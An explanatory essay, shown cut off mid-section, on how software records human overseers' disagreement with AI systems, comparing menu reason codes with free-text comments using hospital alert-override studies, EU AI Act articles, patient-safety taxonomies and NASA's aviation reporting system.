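# Recording Human Disagreement with AI Systems: Reason Codes, Comments and Later Review

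## What is recorded when an overseer disagrees with an AI system

In human oversight of AI, a person called an overseer watches what an AI system proposes or does and has the authority to accept, change or reject it. The overseer may be a doctor whose prescribing software warns that two drugs interact, a caseworker in a benefits office who receives a recommendation to cut a payment, or a software engineer whose AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, asks permission before it deletes a folder. When an overseer rejects the system's output, the software stores some record of the rejection. In the doctor's case, some systems record only that the doctor closed the warning, while others also keep a reason chosen from a menu or a few sentences in the doctor's own words.

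What the interface records about a disagreement matters because other people work from that record later, often without being able to ask the overseer anything. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient works in the real-time layer. A designer who looks for drift across many cases and retrains the model works in the systemic layer, and a compliance officer who can order the retraining works in a separate layer. Unless the radiologist contacts them directly, the designer and the compliance officer learn of the disagreement only through what the interface recorded.

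### Overrides that are not objections

An override is any action that departs from the system's output. An objection is a recorded disagreement with that output, along with any reason the interface captured. People can easily confuse the two because software automatically logs only the override.

People override AI systems for many reasons other than thinking the system is wrong. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a plant operator whose AI system warns that a pump needs replacing. She has a spare pump at hand, so she deliberately ignores the warning to find out whether the prediction comes true. She has rejected the output without deciding whether it is correct. The paper also describes a driver who halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while a group of preschoolers walks past. A doctor might close a warning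 unread because the next patient is waiting, and a caseworker might depart from a recommendation because office protocol sends every claim of that kind to a supervisor.

A caseworker may also think a recommendation is wrong but follow it anyway, because the rules leave no choice or the sum is too small to argue over. Unless the interface lets the caseworker record disagreement without changing the decision, the log shows an ordinary acceptance.

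An override rate is a poor estimate of the error rate. Suppose an office logs 200 overrides in 1,000 recommendations. To conclude that the system is wrong 20% of the time, one has to assume that all 200 overrides were objections, that all the objections were correct, and that all 800 accepted recommendations were correct.

### Four steps, and a namesake's payslip

Before an objection can change anything beyond the single case, people have to notice the problem and record it, count the objection together with others, and decide whether it was right. Information can be lost at each step.

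A benefits office uses an AI system that gathers documents about each claimant and recommends a payment. The system recommends stopping housing support for one claimant, Daniel Reyes, because it has found a payslip for €2,400 a month. The caseworker opens the payslip and sees from the date of birth that it belongs to a different Daniel Reyes.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer needs the right information, has to spot the relevant cue in it, and has to interpret that cue correctly. Here, the date of birth must be on the screen, and the caseworker must look at it and realise that it points to another person and not to a typing mistake. If the interface shows only "monthly income: €2,400", she will probably never think to object.

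Time also limits what overseers can catch. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many of them tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Anything overseers miss at this stage will be absent from every later count, whichever form of record the office uses.

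**Entering.** The caseworker keeps the payment going. The same event can now enter the file in three quite different forms.

| Form of record | What the file holds |
|---|---|
| Reason code | "Data error", from a fixed menu |
| Comment | "Payslip is for another Daniel Reyes. Date of birth doesn't match, and our claimant never worked for this employer." |
| Changed decision | Recommended: stop payment. Decided: continue payment. |

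The code takes a second to enter and is easy to count, but it does not record how the failure happened. The comment does, but it takes some time to write and later to read. The changed decision takes the caseworker no extra effort and records the outcome she thought right, but not her reason for it. A caseworker who accepted the payslip but granted a hardship exception would have left the same record.

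How much a changed decision reveals depends on what the interface lets people change. Herrmann distinguishes rejecting or modifying a decision from altering the data, thresholds or rules behind it for the current case. If the caseworker can remove the payslip from the file and run the recommendation again, doing so identifies the faulty document even if she types nothing. Some people would have overseers choose reasons from a short list, some would have them write freely and let trained readers sort the comments, and some would learn mainly from what overseers did instead of following the recommendation.

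Suppose the office counts 100 objections coded "data error" over a year. In 97 of them the system had used an old address, and in the other 3 it had matched the claimant to someone else with the same name.

The stored codes are then the same label repeated 100 times. They would be identical if there had been 100 old addresses and no namesakes, or 50 of each. So no analysis of the codes alone, whether by bar chart or by the most capable AI model, can show that there were 3 namesakes or which objections they were.

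The manager might see 100 data errors, check a handful, find old addresses and pay for a better address feed. If the count drops to 3 the next year, that looks like a success. But the namesake fault is arguably worse than the old addresses, since it puts one person's earnings into another person's file and can stop a payment to someone entitled to it.

The office could reread the case files, if it still has them and each code links to its case, but that would be a new review of different evidence. A reviewer who rereads 10 of the 100 files at random has about a 27% chance of finding at least one namesake, and would have to reread 63 for a 95% chance.

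Comments would have kept the 3 cases distinct, but somebody has to sort comments before anyone can count them. A person or program that does this is a coder, and the set of categories with their definitions is a taxonomy. Two coders who read the same comment may file it differently, so researchers usually have them code a sample independently and then measure how well they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who assigned labels at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

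$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For example, two coders might sort 100 comments into "data error" and "other", agreeing on 80 and each using each label 50 times. By chance they would both choose "data error" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both choose "other" in another 25%, so chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

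When a category is rare, kappa can be low even though observed agreement is high. Suppose the same coders look for namesakes in 100 comments. Each finds 3, but only 1 comment is on both lists. They agree on that one and on the 95 that neither picked, so observed agreement is 96%, mostly from the easy cases. Chance agreement is 0.03² + 0.97², or about 0.942, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.31. Kappa also measures agreement rather than truth, so two coders who share a misunderstanding can score a perfect 1.

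The last step is adjudication, in which someone later decides, on stated criteria, whether the objection was justified. The namesake case seems simple to settle for anyone who has the payslip and the claimant's identity document, but the adjudicator also needs to know what the system recommended and what the caseworker could see at the time. If the file contains only "data error", the adjudicator must first reconstruct what the objection was.

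### Why hospitals supply most of the evidence

Hospitals have recorded disagreement with computers for decades, through clinicians' responses to clinical alerts. A clinical alert is a warning or recommendation that software shows to a clinician, usually because the conditions of a written rule have been met. A typical rule might trigger a warning when a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The doctor can cancel the order or continue, and many systems display a request for a reason if the doctor continues.

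Alerts on doctors' orders are well suited to studying the four steps. The software can log each alert with the order that triggered it and the doctor's response, so it accumulates many records of overrides without a special study. The same rule triggers alerts for many doctors and patients, which makes the doctors' responses comparable. The patient's chart often lets a researcher check afterwards whether the stated reason was true and whether the override was sensible, and few other workplaces keep such a good independent record.

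Incident reports are the other main source. An incident report is a staff member's account of an event that harmed a patient or could have, such as a wrong dose that a nurse caught before it was given. The form usually combines fixed fields, such as the type of event and its severity, with a narrative of what happened. Reports therefore show what happens when an organisation has to sort thousands of free-text accounts into categories. They also cover events for which nobody had written a rule. Their weakness is that a report exists only if someone noticed the problem and took the trouble to file it, so counting reports does not give the number of incidents.

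Both sources differ from AI oversight. An alert rule is a fixed sentence that a pharmacist can look up and amend, whereas a learned model may fail in ways nobody has written down, and an agent may propose something new at every step. An alert also tends to interrupt a decision the doctor has already made, while the caseworker in the benefits office reads the recommendation before forming a view. An incident report concerns an event in care that may not have involved any computer output. The hospital evidence probably applies best to questions about people, such as how much they will type under pressure, how they use a menu and how well two readers agree. It is a weaker guide to what a list of AI failures should contain.

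### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit assessment and decisions on eligibility for public benefits, so these duties would very likely apply to the invented office. Three articles are relevant to disagreement, but none requires anyone to record a reason for it.

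Article 14 gives overseers the power to disagree with an AI system. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the system's output. The article contains no rule on documenting their decisions.

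According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must allow the automatic recording of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. They need not include those people's reasons for accepting or rejecting the match.

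Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An office that kept logs for only six months and reviewed its objections once a year could have deleted half of the year's logs before the review began.

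An override is arguably an event "relevant" to monitoring and so falls under Article 12's logging rules. That reading seems fair, but it covers only the override, not the reason for it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Other laws may fill part of the gap, since Article 26 leaves deployers' other duties under EU and national law in place. For example, a national rule might require a public office to explain its decisions to claimants, though the explanation need not mention that a caseworker overruled a computer.

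None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed all three articles without changing their wording. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law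 is protective enough to limit some of the Act's requirements, which may include those in Articles 12 and 14.

Technical standards could eventually settle more of the detail, because a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. A draft international standard includes manual interventions and audits among the triggers for logging, according to the summary on iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page. A draft European standard on human oversight has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, according to the table of contents from DIN. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page lists that draft as open for comment until 7 October 2026. If logs recorded these three actions separately, a reader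 could at least tell whether a caseworker ignored a recommendation or undid it after it took effect.

Gaube and colleagues ask for more than the Act requires. Their template for documenting oversight includes an entry for the rationale behind decisions, for accountability and audit. It doesn't specify the form, so either "data error" or the caseworker's two sentences about the other Daniel Reyes would fill the entry.

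## The case for choosing reasons from a short list

People who favour reason codes focus on the people who use the record later, such as a pharmacist deciding whether to release a drug or a manager deciding which fault to fix first. They argue that a busy overseer who would leave a text box empty will still pick a code, and that the list reminds her what kind of reason other people need. Because everyone picks from the same list, an office can also compare its objections with last year's or with another office's. Much of the evidence for this view comes from hospitals that let prescribers type whatever they liked instead of choosing from a list.

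### What prescribers typed into an empty box

*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) studied six medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. When a prescriber ordered a drug that could interact with one the patient already took, the software displayed an alert, and the prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert. The software required a reason for overriding alerts about "critical" interactions, but usually offered no place to give one for the milder "significant" class. The prescriber typed the reason as free text, and it went with the order to a pharmacist, whose approval the prescription needed.

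Grizzle and colleagues collected 291,890 overrides from the year to June 2004. For critical alerts, 53% of the overrides had no reason, although one was mandatory. The researchers suggest that the software accepted a tap of the space bar or the enter key as an answer. Of the reasons that prescribers typed for critical alerts, only 43% were useful to the pharmacist. The pharmacist therefore received a useful reason for about 20% of overridden critical alerts (0.47 × 0.43).

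Two of the researchers judged how useful each typed reason was, without using the patient's records. A reason passed if it clearly showed that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had done something to limit the harm, such as ordering a blood test or changing the dose. "Aware" failed, as did "taking for gout" and the sarcastic remarks. "Patient has been taking the combination" passed only if the prescriber added that the patient had tolerated it, and about half did. The other half may well have meant the same thing but didn't write it. A menu entry reading "has taken both drugs before without problems" would have supplied that detail.

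The paper probably swaps the shares of critical and significant alerts. It puts critical alerts at 72% of the total, but it also reports that 53% of overrides had no reason for critical alerts, 96% for significant ones and 84% overall. If 72% of the alerts had been critical, the overall figure would be about 65%. It comes to 84% if 28% were critical. The 53% and the 43% don't depend on this.

Typed reasons also vary far more in wording than in substance. *Development of an algorithm to assess appropriateness of overriding alerts*, a 2015 paper, describes 5,000 cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which prescribers overrode an alert about a drug outside the hospital's approved list. They had typed more than 1,150 different reasons, which a pharmacist and a physician helped to sort into nine categories. If nine categories cover nearly all the reasons, prescribers could choose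 from those nine, and nobody would have to sort the reasons afterward.

I would not push that inference too far.

The two readers drew the nine categories from what prescribers had typed. A hospital that started with a menu would have had to guess them. Even a good list misses some reasons. In the Veterans Affairs data, about 7% of the overrides with a typed reason fitted none of the named categories.

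Grizzle and colleagues recommended drop-down menus but had not tested one. Their results show that an unguided text box served pharmacists badly, but not that a menu would serve them well. Requiring an entry in the text box might also have prevented some of the blank answers.

### Replacing the box with a menu

Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested a menu of override reasons in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*. In a crossover trial, 20 prescribers entered orders in a simulated prescribing system with alerts for drug interactions and adverse reactions. Each prescriber used both the original design, which had a free-text box, and a new one with a fixed set of reasons. The researchers balanced the order of the two designs so that practice would not favour either, and decided in advance what would count as a clinically appropriate reason.

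With the menu, the number of appropriate reasons rose by a median of 3.0 (interquartile range 3.0, P < 0.0001). Prescribers also rated the new design as more efficient, though this was their impression rather than a measurement of time. On first use, five of the 20 prescribers had trouble finding the new override mechanism, and three thought the navigation meant they could no longer override the alert.

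Those three matter, though they are few, because in a live system a prescriber who believes an alert is final may cancel an order she thinks is right. If a caseworker made the same mistake with an AI recommendation, the log would show only an ordinary acceptance.

The gain is large for such a small trial, but it has at least two explanations. A prescriber who had already planned a blood test might have seen "will monitor" on the menu and remembered to mention it. Another might have had no such plan and picked "will monitor" because it was the most respectable answer available. Each answer would count as an appropriate reason. Because the designers could fill the menu with acceptable answers, a prescriber needs only to click one to score well. Researchers would have to check whether the prescriber went on to order the test to separate the two explanations, but the trial was a simulation with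 no real patients to follow.

Russ and colleagues changed the timing and navigation of the override as well as the method of entry, so some of the improvement may have come from asking at a better moment.

### Why people want everyone to use the same list

The argument for shared categories is older than computers. In the 1830s William Farr, the first medical statistician at the General Register Office of England and Wales, complained that doctors had three or four names for many diseases and used each name for several diseases. He thought a uniform set of names, "however imperfect", would have obvious advantages. Farr later helped prepare the international list of causes of death that became the International Classification of Diseases. In *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, Sherman, Castro and colleagues see patient safety in much the same position as medicine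 in Farr's day.

The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) describes how one serious drug reaction in a New York hospital could lead to four reports, to the hospital itself, the state health department, the national drug regulator and the hospital's accrediting body. Each report used different data fields, so an analyst who wanted to combine them would first have to translate between the schemes, which is expensive.

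The World Health Organization tried to supply a common scheme in its *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009), which divides the description of an incident into ten classes. The three most relevant here are incident type, contributing factors and patient outcome. There are 13 incident types, including medication, documentation and patient accidents. Contributing factors are causes such as poor communication or an understaffed ward. Outcomes include the degree of harm, graded as none, mild, moderate, severe or death.

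The drafters illustrate the split with a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who gets up at night to go to the bathroom and slips. How a coder classifies the fall depends on what happens next.

| Field | The patient is unhurt | Staff find the patient unrousable next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Patient accident: fall | Clinical management |
| Cause | Whatever contributed to the slip | The fall, with staff, workplace and organisational factors |
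| Harm | None | Harmful incident, graded by severity |

A hospital that counted falls by type alone would miss the fall that caused the harm. Because the scheme has a separate field for causes, a search of both fields finds both falls. The example is also inconsistent with the document's list of 13 types, which does not include "clinical management". WHO describes the framework as "not yet a complete classification".

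Splitting an event this way partly addresses the complaint that codes are too coarse. In the benefits office, "data error" covered both old addresses and the payslip of the wrong Daniel Reyes. Suppose the office replaced that single menu with separate menus for six types of wrong recommendation, eight causes and five degrees of harm. The caseworker would see 19 options, which could be combined to describe 6 × 8 × 5 = 240 kinds of event. The three namesake cases would have their own cause, and staff could find them with a simple count, provided that somebody had thought to list "document belongs to another person".

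### The Common Formats in use

The best-known American scheme is the Common Formats, a set of definitions and reporting forms from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Hospitals use them to report voluntarily to patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse the reports under legal confidentiality. The hospital version has a general module for every event and separate modules for particular kinds of event, such as falls, medication and surgery. This version covers events that reached a patient, near misses and unsafe conditions.

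AHRQ runs the largest American coding scheme, and it wants reports to include both fixed fields and narratives (AHRQ, 2024). Fixed fields let analysts combine reports across hospitals and look for trends. AHRQ says narratives "cannot be aggregated" but supply the detail a hospital needs to understand its own event.

According to AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard*, the national database received reports of 3,766,017 events between 2010 and the end of 2025, and anyone can look up how harm or contributing factors vary by event type. The reports are voluntary, and AHRQ warns that they are not a representative sample.

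A smaller Dutch study gives a better idea of what shared categories can reveal. In *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012) used WHO's 13 types to classify 736 staff incident reports, 235 patient complaints and 44 avoidable events found in the charts of patients who had died. Diagnostic problems made up 0.8% of the items from staff reports, 9.7% of those from complaints and 16% of those from charts. A hospital that relied on its staff reports would have concluded that it rarely had diagnostic problems.

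This is strong evidence for a common taxonomy, but not for making people choose a code on the spot, because the researchers assigned the categories afterward from written accounts. The evidence also shows that AHRQ's statement about narratives is too strong, since people can aggregate narratives once somebody has coded them.

Comparing sites also requires them to adopt the same list, and many have not. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a brief by the US health department's inspector general, found that only 23 of the 44 responding organisations that worked with hospitals used the Common Formats in 2023. One organisation told the inspectors that the data hospitals already sent to Medicare about falls was of little use to it. Medicare wanted the data to adjust payments, and the organisation needed different facts to prevent falls.

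### Different people, different harm scores

A common list helps only if people use its categories in the same way. Researchers have tested this most for the harm field, and the results are mediocre.

*The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys in which quality and safety managers scored nine invented events. The first, in 2011, went to 921 managers and used version 1.1 of the scale. The second, a year later, went to 13,280 managers and used version 1.2. Kappa was 0.51 for version 1.1 and 0.47 for version 1.2. With either version, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single score for three of the nine events.

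Nurses, who file many of the real reports, do no better. *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system* (Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and colleagues) reports that nurses at a US cancer centre scored ten scenarios inconsistently. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) found low agreement, with a kappa of 0.21, among 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals who scored nine scenarios. For a mislabelled specimen, 38% of the nurses chose moderate harm, 23% severe harm and 36% the top category, which covers events that may have contributed to a death. The Korean questionnaire took its definitions from an index of medication errors, so it is a less direct test of the Common Formats.

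There is little evidence that the usual remedies proposed for this, better definitions and training, work well. Lee and colleagues reasonably call for training, since their nurses received no instruction in scoring harm for the study. Under the old version of AHRQ's scale, managers struggled to tell "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm". After AHRQ rewrote the scale, they struggled to tell moderate harm from the levels on either side. Experience helped somewhat, since kappa on the new version rose to 0.58 among the more experienced managers.

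*Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* comes closer to testing the effect of training. Nine doctors, nurses and pharmacists attended a standard session on the harm scale and then scored the same 400 cases. Their kappa was 0.51, about the same as the managers' in the surveys. The study had no untrained group for comparison and used a different version of kappa, so training may have helped a little, but it did not bring the raters close to agreement.

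More raters seem to help more than more training. In the same study, the scale's projected reliability reached 0.85 with more than two raters per case. This figure can be high while kappa is moderate because it describes the average of several people's scores. Two raters who differ by one level count as disagreeing, but their average may still separate a serious case from a trivial one.

That remedy fits poorly with the main advantage of codes, that one busy person can enter one in a moment. A sensible compromise would be to ask the overseer only for the type and cause, which she has just seen, and have two or three people judge the harm later. Types may also be easier to agree on. In a study by De Feijter and colleagues, two coders reached a kappa of 0.73 for the main incident type, although they had first discussed 300 reports together.

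Harm is also often unknown when someone files a report. Liang and Gong's *Predicting Harm Scores from Patient Safety Event Reports* used 2,919 reports that experts had scored on the Common Formats scale, and the experts had marked 1,766 of them (about 60%) as "unknown". Harm is even harder to score for an objection to an AI system, because the overseer has often prevented it. To score the Reyes case, someone has to imagine what would have happened if the payment had stopped. It might have led to an eviction, or only to an annoyed phone call and a correction the next day.

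## The case for the objector's own words, coded later by trained readers

People who favour comments think that describing an objection and classifying it are separate jobs. The caseworker who opened the payslip knows what was on her screen and why it looked wrong, but she probably doesn't know whether colleagues have met the same fault or what somebody will want to count next year. So they want her to write down what she saw in a few sentences, and a trained reader who sees many such accounts to choose the categories later. If the categories turn out badly, the reader can re-sort the original comments.

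Advocates often point to American aviation, where NASA has sorted pilots' own accounts of dangerous moments for half a century.

### How NASA handles a pilot's report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential accounts of near misses, mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for most of it, but NASA runs it. An earlier system inside the FAA received few reports because the FAA also punishes people who break its rules. People who report to NASA get limited immunity from those penalties if they file within 10 days and meet other conditions, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

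Cook and Woods (1998), in *A Tale of Two Stories*, describe how the system works and print a talk by Charles Billings, the physician who designed it and got it running. Staff handle each report in roughly this order:

1. The reporter describes the event in their own words, opinions included, and gives contact details on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts read the report within three to five days, according to NASA (2021), and look for dangers that call for a quick warning. Each analyst has at least ten years' experience in a job such as pilot, controller, dispatcher or mechanic.
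3. If several people reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
5. The analysts remove names, flight numbers and anything else that could identify the people involved.
6. They code the report, in 60 or 70 fields by Billings's count, and store the codes with the narrative.

NASA does not verify what reporters write, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*.

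Coding comes last, and the codes serve mainly as an index. A researcher studying confusion over runway numbers uses them to find the relevant reports, then reads the narratives. A wrong code makes a report harder to find but leaves the narrative intact, and a word search may still find it.

Billings thought the readers needed as much expertise as the reporters. NASA rotated retired pilots out of the analyst's job after a while because their knowledge of flying became outdated. By the same standard, whoever reads the caseworkers' comments should have done casework recently.

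One early report shows what a trained reader can do with a single account. A pilot wrote that a Lockheed 1011 had started to roll sharply to one side on leaving Los Angeles, and that it took full opposite control to bring it back. After landing, the flight engineer found two spoilers, panels that reduce a wing's lift, standing up on one wing. The cockpit had no indicator for those two spoilers, and the crew could not see them from their seats. The first officer had walked round the aircraft before departure, but the hydraulic power was off, and without it the control surfaces can rest in any position. Within 24 hours of the report, NASA staff had telephoned the people they thought needed to know. Three similar reports came in later.

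### Billings's argument against counting

"Counting incidents is a waste of time," Billings told the audience, most of whom worked on safety in medicine or other industries. He gave three reasons. First, people choose whether to report, even where the law requires it. Colorado's hospitals, he said, had produced 17 reports in two years. Second, nobody knows the total number of incidents, so the reports can't be used to calculate a rate. Third, condensing a report into a category loses too much of it.

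Only the last reason favours comments over codes. If half the staff never report anything, comments are just as unrepresentative as codes.

The other two reasons also apply less to AI oversight than to hospitals. An office's software can log every recommendation, so the office knows how often caseworkers could have objected. It still doesn't know how many errors they missed, but it can calculate, for example, that they objected to 3% of housing recommendations and 9% of disability ones, and ask why.

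The staff of Billings's own system, ASRS, sometimes counted reports too. When asked for information, they compared parts of American airspace and found that near collisions seemed most likely in the busiest zones around large airports. The FAA, which had been calling those zones the safest place in the air, tried to strip reporters of their legal immunity, but Congress stopped it. The comparison could not give a true collision risk, but it was evidently worth making. Billings's remark is best taken as a warning against treating the count as the result.

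Charles Vincent, a professor of clinical safety research, later applied the argument to British hospitals. In *Incident reporting and patient safety*, Vincent (2007) argued that the monthly totals risk managers produce are largely uninformative, except as a sign of how willing staff are to report. He thought a thorough analysis of a few incidents was probably worth more than a quick look at many. He also pointed out that aviation already had separate databases of accidents, so it never needed voluntary reports for its statistics. An office that relied on comments to discover faults would likewise need something else, such as a check of randomly chosen cases, to measure how common they were.

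### Where the detail gets lost

An override log differs from a comment in much the same way that an automatic altitude record differs from a pilot's report. Equipment detects when an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude, and pilots who know they have been detected often file a report to claim immunity. Cook and Woods concede that these reports are monotonous. But the reports explain how the aircraft strayed, which the equipment does not record, and several airlines changed their procedures as a result.

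Staff accounts of hospital safety events often lose detail before anyone can use them. In *Constructing and re-constructing narratives of patient safety*, Waring (2009) followed such accounts through a large teaching hospital in the UK. As they worked, staff first told stories full of emotion and shared ideas about who was responsible for what. When they turned these stories into incident reports, check-boxes and preset categories removed much of the context and left what Waring calls "narrow narratives". Risk managers then reworked the reports to fit their own assumptions about what the hospital should learn, and the accounts no longer belonged to the staff who had told them.

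A bigger text box would prevent only the first loss. To prevent the second, the hospital would have to keep the original wording alongside the managers' summary. Waring's study is an ethnography of a single hospital, so it can't show how often the missing context would have changed a decision.

The lack of a detailed narrative clearly mattered in at least one case. Cook and Woods describe four operating-room incidents in which an infusion device, which pumps drugs into a patient's vein, delivered them wrongly. Reports about the device in the government's tracking system gave the cause as "operator error" or noted that nobody could reproduce the problem. None contained enough narrative for researchers to compare incidents. When researchers reconstructed the four incidents in detail, they found that the display did not let users tell what the device was doing under the conditions in which the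 incidents occurred. A redesigned display could avoid this without any change to the mechanics. The operators may well have pressed the wrong buttons, but the label "operator error" gave nobody a reason to look at the display.

Erik Hollnagel, who studies human performance, used a comparison from genetics to explain this kind of failure to the same audience. The "phenotype" of an incident is what people could see happen, and its "genotype" is the set of underlying factors that produced it. Hollnagel argued that most classification schemes mix up the two. In the benefits office, the system might give one claimant a namesake's payslip and another claimant a namesake's tenancy agreement. Caseworkers would reasonably code the first as an income error and the second as a housing error, so the two would never be counted together. A reader who saw both comments in the same week might notice that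 the system had confused people with the same name in both cases.

### What a useful account contains

A comment in the objector's own words can still be unhelpful, like the "aware" that prescribers typed into the Veterans Affairs system. Rooksby, Gerry and Smith (2007), in *Incident reporting schemes and the need for a good story*, asked what makes a report useful to the people who have to act on it. They interviewed staff about incident reporting at five hospitals, mainly in anaesthesia, and reproduced the report that most interviewees found the most interesting in a shared system.

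An anaesthetist had prepared a painkiller and a muscle relaxant in correctly labelled 10 ml syringes, but picked up the wrong one and gave the muscle relaxant before the patient was asleep. The patient's breathing became shallow and his blood oxygen fell to 85%. The anaesthetist took a few minutes to notice the mistake, put the patient to sleep and insert a breathing tube. The patient recovered but remembered what had happened, and it distressed him.

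The coded part of that report lists "anaesthetist" and "organisational" as factors, records the harm as a temporary abnormality with full recovery, and records prevention as "probably within current resource". A manager who saw only these codes would learn that someone had made an avoidable mistake. The written part adds that both labels were white, and that anaesthetists probably go by the size of a syringe before they read its label. The writer suggested not preparing muscle relaxants in syringes similar in size to those used for other drugs. Anaesthetists at other hospitals replied that they had seen similar mix-ups.

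Rooksby and colleagues call such a report a good story. The writer selects the plan, the mistake, the recovery and the lesson, which the writer's colleagues need to discuss the case and change something. This selection means the report isn't a neutral copy of events, but calling it a story doesn't mean it is fiction.

The design of the anaesthetists' older departmental forms probably helped. They gave just under half of the front page to free text, under two questions, one about what happened and one about how to prevent it. The rest of the form was a few short fields and, on the back, a list of contributing factors. Anaesthetists said they liked the standard fields because they gave them somewhere to start. A newer hospital-wide form had a larger space for free text but asked for "clear, one sentence 'good' and 'bad' facts".

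Putting two questions above the comment box might have made many of the Veterans Affairs comments more useful, though nobody tested this. For example, people asked "What did you do about the interaction?" would find it hard to answer with just "aware".

Some hospitals go further and discourage staff from recording opinions at all. A member of Billings's audience described instructions, written with lawsuits in mind, to record that a patient fell but not to conclude that she had slipped on water. Billings replied that this threw away the data before anyone had collected it. The caseworker's view that the system matched the payslip by name alone is a similar opinion. It may be wrong, but the developers can use it to decide where to look first.

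### Stories that nobody files

Even a well-designed form is useless if people don't report what happened. At one of the hospitals Rooksby and colleagues studied, managers banned the anaesthetists' departmental reporting scheme and introduced their own. According to an anaesthetist there, reporting fell to about 10% of its previous level. After protests, the old scheme came back for a few months. The managers then introduced a better version that worked, with forms the anaesthetists recognised and discussion of the reports at regular meetings.

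Much of the drop could be due to something other than the form. Staff had received little or no feedback under the failed scheme, and anaesthetists in the study generally believed that managers used hospital-wide reports to blame them.

*Incident reporting or storytelling* (Sanne, 2008) describes Swedish railway technicians who readily told each other about dangerous moments but seldom reported them. A supervisor found it strange that his staff had reported fewer incidents than accidents. One technician answered that it was hard to know what counts as an incident "if nothing happens".

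Two signal technicians, whom Sanne calls Stellan and Samuel, did report one close call. They had gone out one evening to find an electrical fault on a busy line, and the dispatcher was making trains pass slowly. The fault then disappeared by itself. The dispatcher lifted the speed limit without telling the two men, because he expected them to ring before they went onto the track. A train came up behind them at normal speed and they jumped clear.

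Stellan thought they had been too eager to get the trains running again, and that he and the dispatcher had misunderstood each other. The safety officer who handled the report concluded that the men had broken the rules by not reserving the track, and asked whether they knew the regulations. The dispatch centre did not investigate. As with the infusion device, an accurate label ended the inquiry, although this time the reader had a full account. Stellan did not report two later close calls.

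NASA also runs a reporting system for American railways. According to NASA's *Report Processing*, analysts with decades of railway experience read each report. They don't work for the railway that might be at fault, which may matter as much as their experience.

Sanne doesn't think informal storytelling can replace reports. The technicians' stories mostly stayed within the local team. Technicians learned vigilance and care from them, but the stories usually didn't cover causes such as how dispatchers and technicians communicate.

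*Hospital ward incidents through the eyes of nurses* (Tresfon, van Winsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty among nurses on a Dutch neurology ward, based on two and a half years of fieldwork. The nurses prevented harm so constantly in their ordinary work that they struggled to say which events deserved a report. AI oversight has an advantage here because the software can ask for a comment whenever someone overrides it, so the overseer doesn't first have to decide that an incident has taken place.

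### How well readers agree

All this depends on whether readers can sort narratives consistently. Holmström, Järvinen and colleagues tested this in *Inter-rater reliability of medication error classification* (2018) on HaiPro, a reporting system that Finnish hospitals have used since 2007. Staff describe what happened, and a local coder, usually a nurse on the unit, reads the account and fills in a separate classification form. Coders receive only an introduction to the task.

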